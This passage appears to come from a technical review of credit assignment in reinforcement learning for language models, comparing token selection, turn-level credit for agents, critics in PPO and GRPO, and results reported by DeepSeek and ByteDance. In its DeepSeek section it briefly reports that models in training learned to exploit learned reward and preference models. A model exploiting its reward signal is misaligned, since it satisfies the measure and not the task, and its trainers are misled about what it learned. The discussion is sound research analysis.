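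Fan also looked for signals that identify a key step before the model continues from it. Fan scored each signal by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen key step above an ordinary one, where guessing would score 0.5. The entropy of the next token scored 0.53–0.58, and classifiers trained on the model's internal state scored 0.58–0.66, all below the 0.75 that Fan considers useful. For one model, position in the text predicted key steps better than any text signal that takes little compute.

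This is a serious problem for methods that steer a model while it writes. It matters less for training, because a trainer assigns credit after the answer is finished and can use everything that followed. When the text after the step was included, the signals reached 0.79 for Qwen3 and 0.70 for Llama.

Training on only the most uncertain tokens gave 59.0% on MATH500, compared with 64.1% for GRPO. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the same approach scored 63.6% after 25 steps and GRPO scored 63.4%, but both mainly taught the model to stop repeating the problem. A third method updated only a 32-token window around a key step. It moved the model less far from its starting point than GRPO did, but was no more accurate than GRPO when both had moved the model equally far.

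### Training on selected tokens

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, found the opposite with larger models. They trained three Qwen3 base models with DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, and kept only the updates at the 20% of positions where the model was least certain. These updates still used the reward for the whole answer. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

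| Model | All tokens | Most uncertain 20% | Increase in answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7 | 54.2 | 37% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4 | 64.4 | 61% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6 | 70.7 | 24% |

Training on only the other 80% did much worse. Each pair of runs used the same training data and settings, but the answers became longer, and longer reasoning often improves accuracy by itself. Length can't fully explain the gains, since the 8-billion-parameter model wrote 37% more but gained only half a point. The gains grew with model size, which may be why Fan found none with small models.

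It makes sense that the certain tokens were dispensable. In a sample of Qwen3-8B's answers, about half of all tokens had an entropy below 0.01, so the model was nearly sure what came next. As in the translation experiments, a token with probability close to 1 produces almost no update. In the rare case that the model writes a different token there, the update is nearly full size, and GRPO reinforces that token if the answer happens to be correct. Such updates should average out over many answers, but the mask removes their noise immediately.

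For the same reason, the fact that training changes uncertain tokens the most proves little. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that, in a small set of mathematics texts, the 10% of tokens with the highest entropy accounted for 70% of the change in the model's probabilities. Uncertainty is also a poor indicator of whether a token affects meaning. According to *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025), fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens help to plan the solution, while most reflect a choice of phrasing.

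Selecting tokens doesn't always lengthen answers. *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) selects them by a measure of how surprising each one was. In one comparison, accuracy rose from 18.5% to 21.8% while answers became 15% shorter. Two other ranges of the same measure changed accuracy by only +0.6 and −0.1 points, so the result depends heavily on which range is used.

A good test of any selection rule is to compare it with a random choice of equally many tokens. *Not all tokens are needed(NAT)* (2026) proves that training on a random subset leaves GRPO's expected gradient unchanged if each chosen token's loss is divided by its probability of selection. Training on a random fifth of the tokens, with each loss multiplied by five, is therefore a noisier version of ordinary training. The test should also control for position, because in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), updating only the last fifth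 of each answer worked better than updating only the first fifth.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, included a random control. Their method, FlowTracer, uses attention weights to estimate how much of the information passing from the question to the answer goes through each token. Let $W_{ik}$ be the average attention that token $k$ pays to an earlier token $i$. Working backwards from the answer, where $h = 1$, the method computes

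$$h(i) = \sum_{k>i} W_{ik}\,h(k), \qquad W'_{ik} = \frac{W_{ik}\,h(k)}{h(i)}.$$

The value $h(i)$ measures how much of token $i$'s influence reaches the answer. The new weights $W'_{ik}$ divide that influence among all later tokens $k$ and sum to 1. The method then sends one unit of flow from the question through these weights, and multiplies GRPO's advantage by 1.5 for the 40% of tokens with the most flow. The table compares this way of choosing tokens with others by their average accuracy on five mathematics tests, with answers of up to about 1,000 or 8,000 tokens.

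| Tokens with extra credit | Qwen3-4B, 1K | Qwen3-4B, 8K | Qwen3-8B, 1K | Qwen3-8B, 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 37.1 | 44.8 | 39.4 | 50.3 |
| Random | 37.2 | 44.7 | 39.6 | 50.9 |
| Highest entropy | 37.3 | 44.5 | 40.5 | 49.2 |
| Highest attention | 38.6 | 47.2 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| Highest flow | 39.4 | 48.6 | 43.4 | 52.5 |

Only the choice of tokens differs between the last four rows, so the gain of 2 to 4 points doesn't come from larger updates in general. Choosing high-entropy tokens was no better on average than choosing random ones, which suggests that the benefit in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* came from removing the other tokens rather than from emphasizing the high-entropy ones.

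But the gain depends on precise settings. With the smaller model and short answers, factors of 1.2 and 1.8 gave 38.2% and 37.8%, while a factor of 2 gave 33.3%, well below GRPO. If Dong and colleagues chose 1.5 by looking at these same tests, the advantage is partly luck. In their results for Llama-3.1-8B, the random and high-entropy rows are identical on all five tests, so at least one is probably a copying error.

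These runs also vary length with the model and method held fixed. When length increased to 8,000 tokens, the gain over GRPO rose from about 2 points to 4 for the smaller model but fell from 4 to 2 for the larger one, so the runs don't consistently show that finer credit is more valuable for longer text.

### Many turns, few decisions

Agents that use tools produce much longer records than models that only write. Zhang cites a setup for fixing software bugs in which an attempt averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. A turn is one model response followed by a result from the environment. Outcome-only GRPO uses a single reward as the training signal for the whole attempt.

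Pernot and Retault (2026) argue in *Drowning in Routine* that the number of turns matters less than the share of turns that can affect the outcome, which they call the decision density $\rho$. When an agent fixes a bug, deciding which file contains it can settle the outcome, but whether the agent then runs one test or the whole suite makes little difference. If a routine turn has no effect at all, the credit computed from exact values is zero, while the credit GRPO assigns is pure noise.

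If one adds routine turns while keeping the number of decisions fixed, the variance of GRPO's gradient grows in proportion to the number of turns and its average stays the same. The signal-to-noise ratio of exact turn-level credit, divided by that of GRPO, therefore grows as

$$\rho^{-1/2}.$$

If 4 out of 64 turns matter, this factor is 4, compared with a task in which every turn matters. Because noise falls with the square root of the number of attempts, a factor of 4 has the same benefit as making up to 16 times as many attempts. In an artificial environment where Pernot and Retault could set the density exactly, the formula explained 99.9% of the variation in the measured ratio over a fifty-fold range. The environment contained no language model, and its decisions and routine turns were perfectly separate.

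In practice, turn-level credit helps less when the model is nearly certain of its routine actions, because those actions add little noise, for the same reason that tokens it is certain of add little. Its advantage also levels off once the variance of the errors in the values exceeds the decision density. For a density of 1/16 and a success rate of 50%, keeping the variance of a roll-out credit at that level takes about eight continuations at each end of a turn, ignoring constant factors. Doing this for all 64 turns would take about 256 times as much computation as the original attempt.

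### Checking one suspected turning point

Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, avoid most of this cost by evaluating just one part of one attempt. Their method is called PROVER, but it has no prover in the sense used above, because the continuations come from the model in training. It works on groups of eight attempts in which one to three succeeded:

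1. A judge, the language model gpt-5.4-mini, compares the shortest successful attempt with the failed ones and picks up to four consecutive turns that seem to have made the difference.
2. The trainer restores the environment to its state before and after those turns and samples eight continuations from each.
3. If the success rate is higher afterwards, the trainer adds the difference to GRPO's advantage for those turns. Otherwise the credit stays as it was.

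They trained two Qwen3.5 models for 100 updates on household tasks in a text-based simulator (ALFWorld), finding products in a simulated shop (WebShop) and answering questions with a search engine (SearchQA). The comparison includes GRPO with enough extra attempts per group to match PROVER's continuations. GiGPO needs no extra sampling because it compares actions that different attempts took in the same environment state. SPO-chain estimates values at fixed thirds of an attempt, and CriticSearch has a language model label the actions directly. The table gives success rates in percent.

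| Method | ALFWorld, 4B | WebShop, 4B | SearchQA, 4B | Average, 4B | Average, 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 93.8 | 45.7 | 40.9 | 60.1 | 54.1 |
| GRPO, extra attempts | 93.3 | 44.9 | 41.2 | 59.8 | 53.6 |
| GiGPO | 97.0 | 40.9 | 41.8 | 59.9 | 55.5 |
| SPO-chain | 94.3 | 47.5 | 39.9 | 60.6 | 50.5 |
| CriticSearch | 95.3 | 48.1 | 43.5 | 62.3 | 54.3 |
| PROVER | 98.3 | 47.9 | 47.0 | 64.4 | 59.4 |

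PROVER gained 4.3 and 5.4 points over GRPO on average. One control replaced the judge with a random choice of turns and kept everything else the same. With the larger model, that version averaged 59.7%, slightly below GRPO, so roll-outs from random turns added nothing and the benefit depended on choosing the right turns. The judge did not have to be especially strong, since PROVER averaged 62.8% with a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model as the judge and 62.4% with the full gpt-5.4.

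Part of the gain could come from giving successful attempts more weight. The method keeps positive differences and discards negative ones, so even useless turns get a bonus on average. With a constant success rate of 50% and eight continuations at each end, the difference is positive 40% of the time by chance, and the average bonus is about 0.10. Jung and colleagues acknowledge this bias. On SearchQA, 62% of the judge's choices earned a bonus, compared with 20% of the random ones, so the random control also gave successful attempts less extra weight.

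The comparison with SPO-chain is slightly unfair to roll-outs. To save computation, Jung and colleagues applied SPO-chain's credits only to successful attempts and kept GRPO's negative advantages for failed ones. A routine action then gets about zero credit in a success and negative credit in a failure, so the update discourages it on average even though it does no harm. Guo and colleagues' original method estimates values for both successful and failed attempts, so it doesn't have this bias. The bias may explain why the smaller model did worse with SPO-chain than with GRPO.

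The margins of error come from repeated tests of trained models, so they don't measure variation between training runs. The three tasks also differ in much more than length. With both models, PROVER's lead over GRPO was larger in ALFWorld (up to 50 turns) than in WebShop (up to 15). But in SearchQA (up to 30), the lead was the largest of the three tasks for the larger model and the smallest for the smaller model.

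PROVER generated only 2% to 17% more tokens per update than GRPO with the larger model, because it checks so few places. The extra time per update varied more, from 10% on ALFWorld to 62% on SearchQA, where GRPO could have made about 160 updates in the time PROVER needed for 100. The control with extra attempts used larger groups but still made 100 updates. In the equal-compute experiments of Singh and colleagues, GRPO's advantage came from making more updates, and nobody has yet compared PROVER with a GRPO run that makes more updates in the same time.

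## Reports from large training runs

Training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters is too expensive to repeat with one change at a time, so developers' reports usually describe a single run without a control. The developers may have chosen its settings as much to fit memory limits or existing software as to improve accuracy. But these runs involve much longer answers and larger models than most controlled experiments.

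### DeepSeek's move away from step rewards

The Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and tested it with both outcome and step rewards. For outcome rewards, a learned reward model scored each finished answer. For step rewards, a process reward model scored each step, and each token received the sum of the standardized scores from its step onward. With a 1.3-billion-parameter model, step rewards worked better than outcome rewards on both benchmarks.

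Both rewards in this experiment came from learned models, so it doesn't compare step rewards with rewards from a program that checks the final answer. Summing standardized scores can also favour answers because of how many steps they have, as the theory of shaping showed. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model reached 51.7% on MATH after reinforcement learning, but the description of that run doesn't specify the kind of reward.

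A year later, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) described a much larger run that used no learned reward for reasoning. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a base model with 671 billion parameters, rewarding it for a correct final answer and for using the required format. It used outcome-only GRPO with 16 answers to each question and a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer, later raised to 65,536. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 updates. With 512 answers per update, the run used about 5.3 million answers, so much of the noise from giving every token in an answer equal credit could average out.

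DeepSeek lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. It found that steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to check, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels take too much work. The model in training also learns to exploit the reward model, and retraining the reward model takes more computation and complicates the process. DeepSeek still found process reward models useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search. It gives no accuracy figures for the failed attempts and cautions that these failures don't prove the approach can't work.

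Roll-outs from fixed positions and log-ratios for each token avoid the difficulty of defining a step. There is better evidence for the difficulty of judging steps, since *DeepSeekMath* cites an estimate that about 20% of the human labels in PRM800K are wrong. Models that score whole responses can also be exploited. In the last stage of training R1, DeepSeek used preference models of this kind for only the final 400 of 1,700 updates, because longer use led to exploitation.

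DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo. The model marked its reasoning steps with tags, and a pretrained value model guided a search for answers. DeepSeek then trained both models on the results and repeated the process. Text has far more possible continuations than a chess position, so DeepSeek limited how far the search could expand each node, which sometimes made the search settle on poor solutions. The value model was also hard to train well enough for the cycle to keep improving. Values in a search also determine which text the model writes, while VinePPO-style credit uses them only to determine how strongly to reinforce text the model has already written, so this experiment did not test that kind of credit.

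In the only related comparison with published results, DeepSeek trained a 16-billion-parameter model on MATH with PPO, which uses a critic, and with GRPO, which doesn't. PPO did much worse than GRPO at $\lambda = 0.95$ but nearly as well at $\lambda = 1$, where the critic is only a baseline. DeepSeek chose GRPO because PPO needed more tuning, memory and computation. These are good engineering reasons, but they don't show that a critic makes the trained model worse.

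DeepSeek also argues that long reasoning makes the final reward harder to predict, because the model may later revise what it has written. Such revision would also make finer-grained credit assignment less useful, because a mistake that the model nearly always corrects has an advantage close to zero.

### Repairing the critic

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance kept the critic and tried to find out why it failed. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, they trained Qwen2.5-32B on competition mathematics with standard PPO. The model's answers quickly became shorter and its accuracy fell. The researchers identified two causes.

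One problem was the critic's starting point. Trainers commonly start the critic as a copy of a reward model, which has learned to score only finished answers and tends to give unfinished ones lower scores. The predicted value therefore rises as the text gets longer, even if the chance of success stays the same. If it rises by 0.01 per token and $\lambda = 0.95$, tokens far from the end get undeserved credit of about +0.20, and a token ten places from the end gets about +0.08.

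Yuan and colleagues conclude that this bias towards early tokens shortens the answers. However, extra credit that is the same for every possible next token cancels on average, so the critic probably also gave higher values to tokens that made the text look nearly finished, such as a jump to the final answer. A program supplied the terminal reward here. Starting the critic from a reward model may still work in chat training, where the reward model also supplies that reward.

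The other cause was how the critic learned. Standard PPO uses $\lambda$ to compute the critic's training targets as well as each token's credit. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the final reward therefore has almost no weight in either for early tokens. Their targets come almost entirely from the critic's own predictions, so its errors can persist.

VC-PPO first trains the critic on answers from a frozen copy of the language model. During reinforcement learning, it sets $\lambda = 1$ for the critic's targets, so the critic learns to predict the final reward directly from every position. It uses a lower $\lambda$ to compute the credit. The table gives AIME accuracy with a context of about 8,000 tokens.

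| Method | $\lambda$ for the critic's targets | $\lambda$ for the credit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5.6 |
| GRPO | – | – | 35.8 |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.9 | 34.3 |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.95 | 41.3 |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.99 | 41.9 |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 1 | 29.4 |

PPO did worse than GRPO when the critic served only as a baseline (last row). Lowering the $\lambda$ used for credit to 0.99 added 12.5 points. At that setting, the final reward has a weight below 1% for tokens more than about 460 tokens from the end, so most tokens in a long answer get nearly all their credit from changes in the critic's predictions. Those changes must have contained useful information about progress, although the critics' predictions in the VinePPO and TPPO experiments barely distinguished good steps from bad ones.

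Yuan and colleagues also claim, incorrectly, that any value function can be used at any $\lambda$ without biasing the policy gradient. When $\lambda < 1$, the credit also contains predictions for later prefixes, and systematic errors in those predictions can change the direction of training, as they can with roll-out estimates.

With a context of about 16,000 tokens, a model trained with VC-PPO scored 48.8% on AIME 2024, and one trained with GRPO scored 38.9%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the GRPO model was slightly ahead, at 49.4% to 48.8%. ByteDance also used VC-PPO to train an internal model that scored 74 on AIME.

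### VAPO and its seven changes

*VAPO* (2025), also from ByteDance, develops this method further by adjusting the credit's $\lambda$ to the length $l$ of the answer:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{0.05\,l}.$$

This gives 0.98 for an answer of 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000, so a token's credit depends mainly on roughly the next 5% of the answer. VAPO makes seven changes to PPO. The table shows how results on AIME 2024 changed when ByteDance removed each one.

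| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| VAPO | 60 |
| Without pretraining the critic | 11 |
| Without a separate $\lambda$ for the critic | 33 |
| Without adjusting $\lambda$ to length | 45 |
| Without a wider clipping range for increases in probability | 46 |
| Without equal weight for every token in the batch | 53 |
| Without extra imitation of correct answers | 54 |
| Without several answers per prompt | 55 |

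The first three removals show that a badly trained critic can ruin training, but they don't show that a good critic is better than none. The comparison with DAPO, which has no critic and scored 50, is more relevant. However, ByteDance took DAPO's score from an earlier report, and VAPO also trains the model to imitate correct answers, which DAPO does not. Without this imitation, VAPO's lead is 4 points, so the critic may account for less than half of the 10-point difference.

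VAPO matched DAPO's score with 60% as many updates, although each VAPO update also trains a critic. Three VAPO runs all peaked between 60 and 61, which is useful evidence of stability because few large runs are repeated. But the advantage may not carry over to other settings, since VAPO did slightly worse than GRPO with the smaller models in the TPPO experiments.

### A critic used only as a baseline

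In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a much simpler form of PPO on the same 32-billion-parameter base model. They set $\lambda = 1$ and rewarded only correct final answers. The critic was a separate copy of the base model with a randomly initialized output layer. Each batch contained 64 answers to each of 128 problems, and they updated the language model once and the critic twelve times per batch.

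Hu and colleagues' model scored 48.1% on AIME 2024, compared with 47.0% for the model DeepSeek trained from the same base with GRPO. Hu and colleagues emphasize that they needed only a tenth as many updates, but their 1,200 updates used about 9.8 million answers. If DeepSeek used the same batch size as for R1-Zero, its roughly 10,000 updates used only about 5 million. The smaller number of updates is therefore not evidence that the critic made learning more efficient. With 64 answers per problem, the average reward for each problem would also have been a good baseline, but Hu and colleagues did not train a version without a critic.

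In Hu and colleagues' tests, $\lambda = 0.95$ made learning slower and less stable than $\lambda = 1$. This matches DeepSeek's result but not ByteDance's, probably because a lower $\lambda$ helps only if the critic is already accurate. Hu and colleagues did not pretrain their critic, and in standard PPO a lower $\lambda$ also weakens the critic's training signal.

They also got better results without the KL penalty. DeepSeek suggests that PPO's per-token KL penalties add up over the answer and may discourage the model from reasoning at length. GRPO avoids this by putting the penalty in the loss instead of the reward.

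*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) combines several of these repairs. The method trains the critic on final rewards, keeps its predictions within the range of possible rewards and adjusts $\lambda$ to the length of the answer. On models with 1.5 billion to 30 billion parameters, it used one answer per prompt and matched or exceeded a method that compares groups of answers. Needing only one answer could be especially useful for agents, where each extra attempt can take a long time.

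Their critic can also receive a reference answer or grading rubric that the language model isn't given. This information is fixed before the model starts writing, so it can improve a baseline without biasing the gradient. Developers need the critic only during training, so the finished model doesn't need the answer or rubric.

### Signals from a teacher

DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B in two ways. Reinforcement learning on final answers brought it to 47.0% on AIME 2024, while supervised training on text generated by a teacher model, R1, brought it to 72.6%. The second method is ordinary imitation and doesn't assign credit to the model's own unfinished text, but it shows how much a good teacher can improve a model.

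According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek used a version of on-policy distillation for DeepSeek-V4 that compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary at each position, not only for the token the student wrote.

Scoring the whole vocabulary instead of only the sampled token removes one source of noise. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the student gives them probabilities of 0.40 and 0.60 while the teacher gives them 0.10 and 0.90. If the trainer scores only the sampled token, the credit is −1.39 for the first and +0.41 for the second, which averages −0.31 when weighted by the student's probabilities. Scoring the whole vocabulary gives −0.31 whichever token the student wrote.

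A real vocabulary is much larger, so storing all the teacher's probabilities for a long answer would take a lot of memory. DeepSeek instead stores the output of the teacher's last layer and recomputes the probabilities from it when needed. The training software SWIFT has an approximation that saves memory by using only the teacher's most likely tokens.

DeepSeek-V4 shows that one major developer now uses a training signal at every token, but this may not be standard practice. The signal also includes information from a teacher model, so its use is little evidence of whether redistributing a terminal reward would help. None of these reports describe how closed laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic assign credit.

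### One base model, six results

Several developers trained the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, and tested it on AIME 2024.

| Report | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | GRPO | 38.9 |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | GRPO | 47.0 |
| Hu and colleagues | PPO, $\lambda = 1$ | 48.1 |
| Yuan and colleagues | VC-PPO | 48.8 |
| DAPO, as quoted in *VAPO* | DAPO | 50 |
| *VAPO* | VAPO | 60 |

The two GRPO results differ by 8.1 points, almost as much as VC-PPO and GRPO differ in ByteDance's comparison. The developers used different training problems and settings, so comparing scores across reports can't show which way of assigning credit is best.

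R1-Zero shows that uniform credit is enough to train a very strong reasoning model, and the ByteDance results show that a critic can also work on long answers. But DeepSeek has published no version of R1-Zero trained with step rewards or roll-out estimates, so R1-Zero's success doesn't show that either method would have done worse. Small experiments can't fully settle the question, since reinforcement learning greatly improved DeepSeek's larger models but produced no meaningful improvement on AIME in its early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters.
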